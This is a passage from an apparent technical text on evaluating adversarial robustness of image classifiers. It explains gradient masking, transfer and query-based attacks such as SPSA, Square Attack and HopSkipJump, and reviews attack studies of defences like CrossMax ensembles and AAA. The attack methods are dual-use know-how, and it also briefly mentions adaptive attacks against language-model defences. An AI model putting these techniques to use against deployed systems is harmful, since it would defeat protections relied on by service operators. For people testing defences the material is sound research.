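| Inception v3 adv. | 36.3 | 35.6 | 26.6 | 35.2 | 35.9 |
| Inception ResNet v2 | 38.0 | 38.0 | 30.8 | 50.7 | 31.9 |
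| Inception ResNet v2 adv. | 31.0 | 30.3 | 25.7 | 30.6 | 21.4 |

The white-box attack was by far the strongest against the three undefended networks but the weakest against the two adversarially trained ones. The adversarially trained Inception v3 misclassified 22.0% of clean images. Attacking it with its own gradient raised its error to 26.6%, while attacking it with the undefended Inception v4's gradient raised it to 36.3%, an increase about three times as large.

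Tramèr and colleagues then tried 20 black-box attacks, using five methods on three other networks and on all three combined. The strongest attack caused 40.8% error on the adversarially trained model, while the same set caused up to 51.2% on an ordinary Inception v3. Adversarial training had therefore given some protection against black-box attackers, though far less than the single-step result suggested.

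Examples computed on the masked networks were also weaker against other models. Examples from the ordinary Inception v3 caused 39.2% error on the undefended Inception v4, while those from the adversarially trained version caused 31.1%. Examples transfer because networks trained for the same task tend to share some of the directions in which the loss rises. On a masked network, the single step follows a curvature artefact instead, and other networks are unlikely to have the same artefact around the same image.

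These figures are the evidence for Tramèr and colleagues' view that training had weakened the attack itself. However, examples from the adversarially trained Inception ResNet v2 caused 35.9% error on the adversarially trained Inception v3, about as much as examples from undefended networks, which fits this view less well. Still, a tester should include undefended sources, since a source trained with the same defence may have the same fault.

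A failed transfer attack is weak evidence of robustness, because the source model may be too different from the target or the attack method may produce examples that transfer poorly. Tramèr and colleagues found that FGSM examples transferred best, while adding a random first step or taking several gradient steps made transfer less reliable. Results also vary greatly between attacks. The winning defence in the 2017 competition averaged 95.3% accuracy but fell to 11.8% against some of the submitted attacks.

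A model can also resist transferred attacks while remaining vulnerable to white-box attacks. Ensemble Adversarial Training lowered the worst black-box error on Inception v3 from 40.8% to about 34%, but white-box attacks with a random start or several steps caused about as many errors as before.

### Estimating the gradient from queries

If the target returns probabilities, the attacker can compute the loss at any point and estimate its slope. The simplest way, finite differences, changes one input value at a time:

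$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i} \approx \frac{L(x + \alpha e_i, y) - L(x - \alpha e_i, y)}{2\alpha}$$

Here $e_i$ is 1 for value $i$ and 0 for all others. Estimating one gradient takes two queries per value, or 6,144 for a CIFAR-10 image and about 300,000 for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels. To use fewer queries on ImageNet, Boytsov and colleagues changed five randomly chosen squares of 8 by 8 pixels together, which leaves at most a few hundred groups.

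The distance $\alpha$ decides whether the estimate avoids masking. In the one-dimensional example above, the artefact makes the slope at the image −2, although the loss rises to the right over the rest of the budget. The finite difference at the image works out to

$$\frac{L(\alpha) - L(-\alpha)}{2\alpha} = 1 - 3\,e^{-\alpha^2/(2s^2)}, \qquad s = 0.002$$

| Distance $\alpha$ | 0.0001 | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.005 | 0.01 |
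|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated slope | −2.00 | −1.65 | 0.03 | 0.87 | 1.00 |

With a very small $\alpha$, the attacker makes thousands of queries and still gets the same misleading gradient as in a white-box attack. With $\alpha = 0.01$, about 2.5/255, the two points lie outside the artefact and the estimate is correct. A tester should therefore try several values of $\alpha$.

Simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation (SPSA), which Spall proposed in 1992 for general optimisation problems, changes all the values at once. It draws a vector $\Delta$ whose entries are +1 or −1 at random, measures the loss on both sides of the image and averages over $m$ draws:

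$$\hat g(x) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \frac{L(x + \alpha\Delta^{(j)}, y) - L(x - \alpha\Delta^{(j)}, y)}{2\alpha}\,\Delta^{(j)}$$

The attacker then uses $\hat g$ in place of the gradient in PGD. Each step costs $2m$ queries, whatever the size of the image.

This estimate uses fewer queries, but it is noisy. On a linear loss, a single draw gives entry $i$ of the gradient plus a random mixture of all the others. The mixture averages to zero over many draws, but if all 3,072 entries of a CIFAR-10 gradient are the same size, the noise in one draw is about 55 times as large as the entry itself. Averaging 100 draws reduces the noise to about 5.5 times the entry, so the estimate has the right sign for about 57% of the entries. A step along those signs raises the loss by about 14% as much as an exact step of the same length. The rough step takes 200 queries instead of 6,144, so many rough steps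 can still raise the loss more than a few exact ones using the same number of queries.

Uesato and colleagues used SPSA to test defences in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018). They argued that a defence may make the usual attacks less successful without lowering the real risk, and called this "obscurity to an adversary". Their gradient-free attacks reduced the accuracy of several recent defences to near zero. They reached a conclusion similar to that of the obfuscated gradients study from the same year, without needing a substitute for the component of each defence that obstructed the gradient.

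SPSA can fail because the attacker averaged too few draws, took too few steps or chose a poor $\alpha$. It also fails if the loss is completely flat around the image, for instance because the true label's probability rounds to exactly 1.

### SPSA in the kernel-machine study

SPSA was weaker than PGD on most of the models that Yadav and colleagues tested, but it exposed severe masking in one type. These were random-feature classifiers, which approximate a kernel machine by passing the image through thousands of random waves and training a linear layer on the results. The Gaussian and Laplacian versions draw the frequencies of the waves from different distributions. Both models below used 50,000 features, and the figures are accuracies in percent:

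| Model and dataset | Attack | No attack | 1/255 | 8/255 | 20/255 | 55/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, clothing pictures | PGD | 89.66 | 84.63 | 42.91 | 6.85 | 0.00 |
| Gaussian, clothing pictures | SPSA | 89.66 | 85.69 | 49.19 | 15.96 | 0.07 |
| Laplacian, Japanese characters | PGD | 89.43 | 87.22 | 84.62 | 81.08 | 59.37 |
| Laplacian, Japanese characters | SPSA | 89.43 | 77.11 | 30.12 | 8.55 | 8.04 |

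Because the datasets differ, it is most useful to compare the two attacks on the same model. At 8/255, the Laplacian model appeared 84.62% accurate under PGD, but SPSA reduced its accuracy to 30.12%.

Yadav and colleagues attribute the masking to the Laplacian model's heavy-tailed distribution of frequencies, which produces some extremely rapid waves. A wave's slope grows with its frequency, so these few waves can dominate the gradient even though their slopes soon reverse. SPSA estimates the slope by comparing two points some distance apart, so along a single line a wave of height 1 adds at most $1/\alpha$ to the estimate, whatever its frequency. The rapid waves therefore matter much less. The Gaussian model also draws some high frequencies, but they think PGD can recover from these over several steps. They acknowledge that they haven't fully explained the masking.

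Their results showing no sign of masking in the other models are less informative, because SPSA was often a very weak attack. On a Gaussian support vector machine, another kind of kernel machine, PGD reduced accuracy on the Japanese characters to 13.68% at 32/255, while SPSA reduced it only to 71.08%. Even if masking had made PGD fail on half of all the images, PGD would still have looked like the stronger attack. The comparison can reveal masking only when masking weakens PGD more than the lack of a gradient weakens SPSA.

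### Random search: Square Attack

Square Attack, which Andriushchenko and colleagues published in 2020, doesn't estimate a slope at all. It needs the model's scores or probabilities, and AutoAttack allows it 5,000 queries per image. It works as follows:

1. Change the image in vertical stripes, moving each stripe up or down by the full budget at random.
2. Pick a random square and reset each colour channel inside it to the original plus or minus $\epsilon$.
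3. Keep the new square if it reduces the true label's lead over the best wrong label. Otherwise, undo it.
4. Repeat with gradually smaller squares until the label changes or the queries run out.

Nearly all the points it tries lie at the edge of the budget, so an artefact close to the image has little effect. In the one-dimensional example, the equivalent search would compare the losses at −0.031 and 0.031 and find the best point immediately.

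Square Attack works only if some of its random squares help, and it may run out of queries before it finds them. Boytsov and colleagues ran it on an undefended vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches, with an ImageNet perturbation budget of 4/255. PGD reduced accuracy to 0%, but Square Attack reduced it only to 18%. Similar accuracy under Square Attack would therefore not be evidence that a defended model is robust.

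### Attacks that see only the label

Some systems return only a label, so an attacker can't estimate the loss. Tramèr and colleagues noted that a query-based version of their attack, which begins with a random step, wouldn't work on these systems. Label-only attacks start with an image that the model already labels differently from the original, such as a picture of something else. The attacker moves it towards the original, using a binary search to find where the label changes. Ten queries are enough to locate that point to within a thousandth of the starting distance.

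The attacker then looks for a nearer point along this boundary. The Boundary Attack, which Brendel and colleagues introduced in 2017, tries random moves and can take hundreds of thousands of queries per image. HopSkipJump, which Chen and colleagues published in 2019, usually takes thousands to tens of thousands because it estimates the direction that leads deeper into the wrong label:

$$v = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B} \phi(x' + \delta u_b)\,u_b$$

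Here $x'$ lies on the boundary, each $u_b$ is a random direction, $\delta$ is a small distance, and $\phi$ is 1 if the model's label is wrong and −1 if it is right.

Saturated probabilities and artefacts near the original image don't affect this search, because it uses neither the loss nor the slope at the image. It starts from an adversarial example, so failure means only that the nearest one it found was outside the budget. A closer one may lie on another part of the boundary.

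### A front end and a random ensemble

All the query-based attacks rely on comparing the target's outputs, so a defence can disrupt them by making those outputs inconsistent, and some defences do this on purpose. Boytsov and colleagues showed how easily this happens when they combined randomness with gradient masking. They placed the briefly trained denoiser described above in front of ensembles that again chose one of three networks at random for every query.

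The table gives accuracies in percent for a ResNet-18 on 500 CIFAR-10 images with a budget of 8/255, and for a vision transformer on 200 ImageNet images with a budget of 4/255. The attack in the last column uses BPDA to ignore the front end on the backward pass. The 99% confidence intervals extend up to 6 points either way for CIFAR-10 and up to 10 for ImageNet.

| Model | No attack | PGD | Square Attack | PGD with finite differences | BPDA |
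|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, single network | 91 | 0 | 1 | 3 | – |
| CIFAR-10, single with front end | 91 | 88 | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10, ensemble | 92 | 2 | 76 | 66 | – |
| CIFAR-10, ensemble with front ends | 91 | 89 | 74 | 64 | 3 |
| ImageNet, single network | 83 | 0 | 18 | 60 | – |
| ImageNet, single with front end | 82 | 79 | 21 | 62 | 0 |
| ImageNet, ensemble | 83 | 0 | 18 | 58 | – |
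| ImageNet, ensemble with front ends | 82 | 80 | 69 | 68 | 0 |

On single networks, the front end raised accuracy under PGD from 0% to about 80% or more, but left accuracy under the black-box attacks almost unchanged. Square Attack exposed the masking on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The finite-difference attack exposed it clearly only on CIFAR-10, because on ImageNet even undefended networks kept about 60% accuracy under that attack.

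The ensembles with front ends resisted every attack except BPDA. The front ends stopped gradient attacks such as PGD, while the ensemble's randomness stopped black-box attacks. The CIFAR-10 ensemble without front ends had no gradient masking, and PGD reduced its accuracy to 2%. Square Attack left its accuracy at 76% because randomness alone made the black-box attack fail, even though the ensemble had almost no robustness.

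Square Attack probably fails here because it compares each new loss with the best one so far. If the best loss came from a lucky choice of network, later improvements may not beat it, and the search stalls. Finite differences have a similar problem, since the two queries may go to different networks. If their losses differ by 0.5 and $\alpha$ is 0.01, the error in the estimated slope is 25. An attacker could send each query many times and average the answers, but this would multiply the number of queries.

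On ImageNet, the ensemble without front ends was no harder to attack than a single network. This may be because its three members were copies of the same ready-made network, so choosing among them at random made no difference until each had its own front end.

The transformer ensembles with front ends kept 74% accuracy on CIFAR-10, 54% on CIFAR-100 and 63% on ImageNet under AutoAttack's gradient attacks with averaging, followed by Square Attack. The leading models on RobustBench at the time had 71.1%, 42.7% and 59.6%. BPDA reduced the ensembles' accuracy to between 0% and 3%.

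Adversarial training of the classifier only narrowed the gap. After training with a budget of 8/255, an ensemble with front ends kept 80.2% accuracy under the same set of attacks, and 45.2% when the examples came from the classifiers without their front ends. These networks had some real robustness, but the standard test made it look nearly twice as high.

Boytsov and colleagues also compared exact and estimated gradients on 2,000 CIFAR-10 images, using three adversarially trained networks without front ends. Ordinary PGD, which uses exact gradients, left 42%, 53% and 52% accuracy, while finite differences left 53%, 62% and 65%. Exact gradients therefore gave the stronger attack on all three networks, as expected. In networks with front ends, the gradients contained no invalid numbers, and only 10% to 30% of the values were close to zero. Vanishing gradients therefore don't explain the result.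 The likely cause is misleading gradient directions, though the experiments don't show why such brief training produces them.

### Why agreement between attacks proves nothing

The ResNet-18 ensemble with front ends had a true robust accuracy of at most 3%, but the standard attacks left its accuracy much higher. Gradient attacks with averaging, followed by Square Attack, left 70%, Square Attack alone left 74%, and finite differences left 64%. Because three quite different attacks gave similar results, a tester who had only these attacks might have concluded that the true robust accuracy was about 65%.

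Each of the three results is only an upper bound on robust accuracy, so the true value could be anywhere from 0% to 64%. The results agreed because the front ends had stopped the gradient attacks and the randomness had stopped the query attacks. When a black-box attack does no better than a white-box one, both may have missed the same adversarial examples.

Agreement between attacks is even less informative when they share a weakness. *Efficient Adversarial Malware Defense via Trust-Based Raw Override and Confidence-Adaptive Bit-Depth Reduction* (Chaudhary and Doppalpudi, 2025) presents a malware detector that rounds its input features more coarsely when its confidence is low. Several attacks succeeded 31% to 37% of the time, and Chaudhary and Doppalpudi take this consistency as a sign of "genuine robustness". But the attacks they list, from FGSM to AutoPGD, all rely on the gradient. Although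 they pass gradients through the rounding step, as BPDA would, they also suggest that the rounding disrupts the gradient in one of the attacks. If it does, it may disrupt the gradient in the others too.

To check whether a black-box attack is strong enough to be worth running, a tester can remove the supposed source of robustness, keep any randomness, and run the attack with the same settings. When the front ends are removed from the CIFAR-10 ensemble, Square Attack still leaves 76% accuracy, even though PGD breaks the same networks almost completely. The 74% accuracy with the front ends is therefore not evidence of robustness. The tester should also check that the model is in evaluation mode. Boytsov and colleagues point out that a PyTorch model left in training mode by mistake keeps switching off neurons at random, which makes it behave much like a random ensemble.

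## A complete evaluation: the "Ensemble everything everywhere" defence

To evaluate a defence completely, a tester has to notice that an attack failed for the wrong reason, repair it and measure again. One recent case shows all of these steps. In August 2024, *Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) presented an image classifier that seemed to rival the most robust published models without adversarial training. Three months later, Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues (2024) reported in *Gradient Masking All-at-Once* that it was hardly robust at all. Their first attack was seriously flawed because it exceeded the perturbation budget, but a corrected one still removed most of the claimed robustness.

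### Several resolutions and several layers

The defence starts by making four versions of each 32-by-32-pixel CIFAR image. It keeps one at full resolution, shrinks the others to 16, 8 and 4 pixels a side, and enlarges them to 32 again. It adds random noise to each version, shifts it by up to three pixels, and slightly changes its contrast and colour. The network receives all four as one input with 12 colour channels instead of three. The idea comes from the small, involuntary movements of the human eye, which keep shifting the picture on the retina.

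Fort and Lakshminarayanan give the strength of the noise as 0.1 in one place and 0.2 in another, on the 0-to-1 scale. Even 0.1 is about three times the usual attack budget of 8/255.

The defence also uses the network's intermediate layers. Fort and Lakshminarayanan trained a small linear classifier on the output of each layer to predict the label. When they attacked only the final output of an ordinary network, the classifiers on most of the earlier layers still gave the right label. For example, when the network labelled an attacked image of a dog as a car, the classifiers on the middle layers still labelled it a dog. However, an attacker who knows about the intermediate layers can target many of them together.

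### The CrossMax rule on a small table

Averaging the layers' scores would be risky, because one layer with an enormous score for the wrong label could outweigh all the others. Fort and Lakshminarayanan therefore designed a rule called CrossMax. They took the idea from Vickrey auctions, where the winner pays the second-highest bid and so gains nothing from an exaggerated one. If $Z_{n,c}$ is the score that layer $n$ gives to label $c$, the rule is

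$$A_{n,c} = Z_{n,c} - \max_{c'} Z_{n,c'}, \qquad B_{n,c} = A_{n,c} - \max_{n'} A_{n',c}$$

The final score of each label is the third-highest $B_{n,c}$ among the layers. Suppose that five layers classify a picture of a cat, and that an attacker has made layer 5 extremely confident that it is a dog (the numbers are invented):

| Layer | Cat, $Z$ | Dog, $Z$ | Lorry, $Z$ | Cat, $B$ | Dog, $B$ | Lorry, $B$ |
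|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −2 | −1 |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 0 | −3 | 0 |
| 3 | 5 | 4 | 0 | 0 | −1 | −3 |
| 4 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 0 | −4 | −4 |
| 5 | 2 | 20 | 1 | −18 | 0 | −17 |
| Mean of $Z$ | 4.0 | 5.6 | 0.6 | | | |
| Third-highest $B$ | | | | 0 | −2 | −3 |

The highest score in layer 1 is 3, so subtracting it turns that layer's scores into 0, −2 and −3. After the same step in every layer, the best value for "lorry" is −2, in layer 2, so the second subtraction raises all the lorry values by 2. The mean gives "dog" because of layer 5 alone, while CrossMax gives "cat", and would still do so if layer 5's dog score were 200 instead of 20.

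The same table shows how CrossMax can mislead an attack. The final score for "cat" stays at exactly 0 as long as three layers give "cat" their highest score, so its gradient is zero. The final score for "dog" comes from layer 1, and its gradient contains no information about layers 2, 3 and 4. If the attacker raises the dog score in layer 1 by more than 1, layer 3 moves into third place and the gradient suddenly depends on that layer instead. To change the label, the attacker has to make at least two more layers favour "dog", but the gradient for "dog" depends on only one layer at a time. Fort and Lakshminarayanan saw this switching as a strength because the attacker's target keeps changing. In the terms of the 2018 study, the switching shatters the gradient and the noise makes it stochastic.

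### The claimed accuracy

Fort and Lakshminarayanan tested the defence with the version of AutoAttack for random models. Their best classifiers combined three copies of the whole system, each built from a ResNet152 pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on CIFAR. They reported about 72% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 at a budget of 8/255. With some single-step adversarial training, the figures rose to about 78% and 51%. The best models on the RobustBench leaderboard had 73.71% and 42.67%. The work also appeared as a poster at a NeurIPS 2024 workshop.

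Their results also include the accuracy left after the last of AutoAttack's two attacks, which is lower than the headline accuracy every time:

| Dataset | Adversarial training | Headline accuracy | After the last attack | Best on RobustBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | No | 71.88 | 68.75 | 73.71 |
| CIFAR-10 | Yes | 78.13 | 72.65 | 73.71 |
| CIFAR-100 | No | 48.16 | 37.32 | 42.67 |
| CIFAR-100 | Yes | 51.28 | 43.04 | 42.67 |

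Fort and Lakshminarayanan describe adversarial accuracy as the network's accuracy when it classifies the attacked images again. The headline figures therefore probably come from new random draws, on which some of the attacks no longer work. This is a reasonable way to score a random defence, but the defence's lead over other models depends heavily on it. By the other count, the lead disappears on CIFAR-10 and shrinks to 0.4 points on CIFAR-100. The CIFAR-10 tests also used only 128 images, so the 78.13% has a standard error of nearly four points.

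Neither count helps if the attack was weak. Fort and Lakshminarayanan ran the random version of AutoAttack at the very end and didn't tune the defence against it, but they also didn't design an attack specifically for their defence.

### Why meaningful gradients seemed to rule out masking

Following this classifier's gradients changed images in ways a person could recognise, whereas masked gradients usually look like noise or vanish. Fort and Lakshminarayanan followed the gradients for 400 steps towards a chosen label. A pear turned into two apples when an edge appeared down its middle, and the white of a cloud became the snow on a mountain. Starting from a plain grey square, the same method produced recognisable pictures for the labels in CIFAR-100, while an ordinary network gave only noise-like patterns.

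Researchers call such gradients perceptually aligned. Fort and Lakshminarayanan worked from the hypothesis that a model is robust if attacks on it typically look meaningful to people. The argument is attractive because a gradient that produces a recognisable apple must contain information about apples, so it can't be useless. Zhang and colleagues say this evidence is perhaps even more convincing than the benchmark results.

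It is still unreliable evidence, partly because the pear and the cloud could change by up to 128/255, sixteen times the budget of 8/255. A gradient can point towards apples over that distance and still be a poor guide to the loss within the budget. A picture of an apple also shows only that one perturbation leading to the wrong label looks meaningful. A much smaller, noisier perturbation may also lead to it.

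The defence paper itself gives a further reason to doubt that meaningful pictures are evidence of robustness. Fort and Lakshminarayanan also produced recognisable pictures by attacking ordinary classifiers and CLIP, a model that matches images with text, although nobody had made these models robust. They built the perturbation from pieces at many resolutions and added noise and random shifts during the attack. The defended classifier contains similar processing, so any gradient that passes back through it is a sum of pieces at several resolutions. The meaningful pictures from the defended classifier may therefore come largely from this processing.

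Fort and Lakshminarayanan checked for accidental masking. On a CIFAR-100 model with light adversarial training, they replaced the final ranking step of CrossMax with a plain mean. Accuracy fell from 57.81% to 39.06%, or to 40.62% when they also dropped the two subtractions. They argued that the fall would have been much larger if CrossMax had been masking gradients. But all three versions included the random noise, so any masking it caused would have raised all three figures. They also attacked each version separately. Testing the CrossMax version on adversarial examples made against the mean version would have been more informative.

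### Two signs that the attack had failed

Zhang and colleagues first plotted the loss around test images with the defence's randomness switched on, then with it off. They needed both plots because fresh noise at every point makes even a smooth model look jagged. If the surface becomes smooth without the noise, averaging the gradient should be enough to make the attack work. Any remaining roughness must come from the network or from CrossMax, the defence's method of combining predictions, and the attacker has to deal with it separately. They concluded that the randomness and CrossMax both masked the gradient.

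They also ran the binarisation test, and the attack found the planted adversarial example only 60% of the time, below the required 95%. Zhang and colleagues had to build a better attack to find out how robust the defence was.

### The attack step by step

Zhang and colleagues attacked the code that Fort and Lakshminarayanan had released, not their strongest models. The accuracies below, in percent, come from the corrected version of their paper, with a budget of 8/255:

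| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 61.8 | 47.9 |
| PGD with more steps | 54.0 | 34.6 |
| Transfer from a version without CrossMax | 32.6 | 22.2 |
| Gradients averaged over random draws (EOT) | 27.5 | 19.5 |
| Further tuning | 11.3 | 13.8 |
| Best of both attacks for each image | 10.9 | 13.6 |

Each figure is an average over ten runs on 100 images, and the paper gives the standard deviation between runs. Using only 100 images adds a separate standard error of about five percentage points for accuracies near 50% and three points for those near 11%. The 95% intervals for the last row are roughly 6% to 19% on CIFAR-10 and 8% to 22% on CIFAR-100. The fall from AutoAttack to the final attack is far too large to be chance, but the small differences between neighbouring rows are less certain.

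Running PGD for longer already removed 8 points on CIFAR-10 and 13 on CIFAR-100. This step used no knowledge of the defence, so AutoAttack had been a weak test here.

In the most revealing step, the transfer attack, Zhang and colleagues computed adversarial examples on a copy of the model without CrossMax, then tested them on the complete defence. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by another 21 points. If CrossMax had made the classifier robust, examples made without it should have failed much more often. CrossMax had mainly hidden an adversarial direction that the layers underneath still shared. Removing a component from both the forward and the backward pass had worked badly in the 2018 study, but CrossMax comes after all the layers, so removing it doesn't change any layer's input.

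Averaging the gradients lowered accuracy by only 5 points on CIFAR-10 and 3 on CIFAR-100. These drops may understate the effect of the noise, because the benefit of each repair depends on the ones before it. A long attack is exposed to new noise at every step, so it already averages the noise to some extent.

Further tuning of the attack lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by another 16 points, more than averaging and longer PGD did together. A tester who stopped after EOT would have applied all the standard repairs and still overestimated the accuracy by a factor of about 2.5.

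Counting an image as broken if either of two attacks succeeded made almost no difference. The attacks seem to have missed nearly the same images, either because those images had no adversarial example within the budget or because both attacks shared a weakness. The final figures are therefore still upper bounds.

### The attackers' own error

The first version of the attack paper, from November 2024, reported accuracy near zero. Fort tried to reproduce this with his own code, which tracked the size of the perturbation, and got inconsistent results. He then examined the attackers' code and found that its perturbations exceeded the allowed size. Zhang agreed with his assessment in an email on 10 December, and Tramèr, the senior author, apologised publicly two days later. Fort (2025) described the error the following January in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against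 Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*.

The attack ran PGD for up to 20 rounds. Each round started from the previous round's output, and the code kept every pixel value within 8/255 of that output instead of the original image. A pixel value of 120 could therefore reach 128 in the first round, 136 in the second and 144 in the third, although the budget allowed at most 128.

Published figures differ on how far the perturbations exceeded the budget of 8/255. Fort gives a maximum of 160/255, or 20 times the budget, but his example image has a perturbation of 83/255, a little over ten times the budget. The maximum appears to come from multiplying 8/255 by the 20 rounds. Typical perturbations were probably smaller, because he measured about 15.8/255, 23.6/255 and 30.5/255 after two, three and four rounds, which is already slightly less than 8/255 per round. Zhang and colleagues mention both a factor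 of ten and a limit of $k \cdot 8/255$, which fits a perturbation that can grow by one full budget in each of $k$ rounds. The figures are compatible if some are for a particular image and others are for the worst case.

With 83/255, an attacker can visibly change a picture, so the near-zero result was no evidence of how the defence performs at the stated budget. The error may have escaped notice because the researchers attacking the defence expected it to break and so had little reason to doubt the result.

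### Checking the images with a separate script

Zhang and colleagues recommend a simple safeguard. One script carries out the attack and saves the adversarial images. A second script, which shares no code with the attack, loads the saved images and the original test set, and then does two things:

1. It computes the largest difference between each saved image and its original, and rejects any image over the budget.
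2. It runs the complete defence on the remaining images and measures the accuracy.

This would have caught the error, because the second script takes the originals from the dataset rather than from the attack. It would also catch an attack that finds a correct image but returns the wrong one. With a random defence, the second script provides the fresh random draws needed for a fair measurement.

Saving the adversarial images in an ordinary 8-bit format also tests whether they still work after rounding. If the originals have whole-number pixel values from 0 to 255, rounding a valid change to the nearest whole number can't take it past a budget of 8. An adversarial example that stops working after rounding was already very fragile. Publishing the saved images also lets the defenders repeat the measurement without understanding or trusting the attack code.

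### What remains of each side's claim

Zhang and colleagues published their correction in February 2025. Their original figures were wrong, and the released classifiers may have a little real robustness, since they still classified about one image in nine correctly under attack on CIFAR-10 and one in seven on CIFAR-100. Their main claim, that the defence masked its gradients, still holds, and its accuracy under a properly bounded attack was less than a third of what AutoAttack had measured.

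Fort objects that the evaluation used a quick demonstration model. For a stronger version that uses all 54 layers he examined in a ResNet152, he reports a preliminary accuracy of more than 20% on CIFAR-100 under his own bounded attacks. This figure may well be right, and given the sample size, it doesn't conflict with the 13.6% measured on another model. But it is less than half of both the 48% in the original paper and the 42.67% that the best model on RobustBench had. Even Fort's own figures no longer support the claim that the defence matches or beats adversarial training.

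*Rethinking Adversarial Examples* (Jabary, 2025), a master's thesis, reaches a similar conclusion from independent experiments with the released implementation. It finds the approach promising but concludes that robustness with no trade-offs is still not possible without adversarial training.

Fort makes a different argument about the attacks that succeed. He showed a lecture audience two of the attacked images with a short list of possible labels. Most people took an attacked house for a road, as the model had, and an attacked sea for a mountain. If a perturbation within 8/255 changes what a picture shows, the old label is no longer correct and the model hasn't made a mistake.

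The point is fair in principle, because the budget only approximates what people notice, and CIFAR images are so small that changing every pixel by 8/255 can matter. But two images and a short list of answers are very little evidence. For the original claim on CIFAR-100 to hold, changes of this kind would have to account for about 34 of every 100 test images, the gap between 47.9% and 13.6%. Testing that would require showing people a random sample of successful attacks alongside the unattacked images and letting them choose any label.

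Similar reversals happen outside image classification, whether or not masked gradients are the cause. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports that adaptive attacks defeated most of 12 published defences for language models.

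## What hiding gradients on purpose can and cannot buy

Most defences described so far were designed to make the classifier robust, and masked its gradients as a side effect. Other researchers mislead the attacker on purpose. They accept that adversarial examples exist within the perturbation budget and try to stop a particular kind of attacker from finding them, usually someone who sends pictures to an online service and never sees the model's weights. For such a service, the worst case over all possible attacks may matter less than what an outsider can find with a limited number of queries.

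### Scores that lead the search astray

Square Attack and similar attacks keep a change only if it reduces the true label's lead over the best wrong label. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Attack on Attackers*, designed a defence called AAA that makes this rule fail by altering the scores after the model has computed them. Let $m$ be the lead of the model's chosen label, measured in logits. The linear version of AAA divides the possible leads into intervals of width $\tau = 6$, finds the midpoint $c$ of the interval that contains $m$, and reports a lead of

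$$m' = c - (m - c), \qquad c = \tau\left(\lfloor m/\tau \rfloor + \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

Within each interval, the reported lead rises as the true lead falls:

| True lead $m$ | 8 | 7 | 5.9 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported lead $m'$ | 10 | 11 | 0.1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |

When an attack gets the true lead down to 5.9, the reported lead is 0.1. The attack then rejects every change that would bring the true lead closer to zero, unless a single change removes the whole lead. The reported lead stays positive, so the label doesn't change.

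On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, 2,500 queries of Square Attack reduced an undefended network's accuracy to 0.09%. The same network kept 80.59% accuracy with AAA, while an adversarially trained network kept 67.44%. Adversarial training also lowered clean accuracy to 87.02%, while AAA left it at about 95%. AAA adds about 0.15 milliseconds per image and needs no retraining. It also adjusts the scores so that stated confidence is closer, on average, to the model's actual accuracy. Individual scores can still mislead an honest user, because the formula reports a larger lead for an image whose true lead is 1 than for one whose true lead is 5.

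Chen and colleagues assume that the attacker sees the scores but knows neither the model nor the defence. They acknowledge that AAA doesn't improve worst-case robustness and say that any gain under AutoAttack would be undesirable. It also offers no protection against label-only or transfer attacks, because an image that fools the original model still fools the defended one. They argue that these attacks are less of a threat in practice, since label-only attacks need thousands of queries and transfer attacks need access to the target's training data.

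Their own results cast some doubt on the second part of this argument. QueryNet, an attack that trains copies of the target on its answers, reduced accuracy under AAA to 49.63%. Papernot and colleagues had also fooled a commercial service with a substitute trained only on the labels the service returned.

### Reversing the search

An attacker who suspects that the scores run backwards can search in the opposite direction. When Chen and colleagues tried this with 100 queries, accuracy under the linear version fell from 81.36% to 57.31%. They therefore designed a second version, AAA-sine, in which the reported lead follows a wave and misleads the attacker in only part of each interval. The reversed search reduced its accuracy only from 78.34% to 76.41%.

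The test was too weak to support their claim that AAA-sine resists adaptive attacks. *Dashed Line Defense* (Fu, Guo and Luo, 2026) allowed 2,500 queries and let the attack change direction. The attack starts by lowering the reported lead, then switches between raising and lowering it whenever a fixed number of attempts in a row fail. One of the two directions is correct on any stretch of the wave.

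Fu and colleagues attacked 1,000 ImageNet pictures with a budget of 0.05. They also tried simulated annealing, which sometimes accepts a worse score in order to escape a trap. These are the accuracies in percent for a RegNet-Y network:

| Defence | Ordinary Square Attack | Changing direction | Simulated annealing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.1 | 6.9 | 61.5 |
| Random input noise | 53.8 | 58.2 | 58.4 |
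| AAA-sine | 61.7 | 41.5 | 62.6 |
| AAA-linear | 79.9 | 17.5 | 68.5 |
| Dashed Line Defense | 76.4 | 77.7 | 66.3 |

Changing direction removed most of AAA-linear's protection and about a third of AAA-sine's. The pattern was the same on two other networks. The noise defence withstood these attacks, but none of them averages repeated queries, which is the obvious way to attack random noise.

The last row is Fu and colleagues' own defence, which cuts each interval into narrow stripes. As the true lead grows, the reported lead rises in one stripe and falls in the next, so neither direction is reliable for long. They argue that this defence is stronger than AAA against adaptive attackers because its lowest accuracy under any of their attacks was 66.3%. But the attack that produced this figure, simulated annealing, left an undefended network with 61.5% accuracy, so most of the 66.3% is due to the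 weakness of the attack.

The formulas also suggest a much better attack. If $b$ is the lower end of the interval and $h$ is a constant set to 0.3, the defence reports one of two values:

$$m' = b + h\tau + (1-h)(m-b) \qquad \text{or} \qquad m' = b + h\tau - h(m-b)$$

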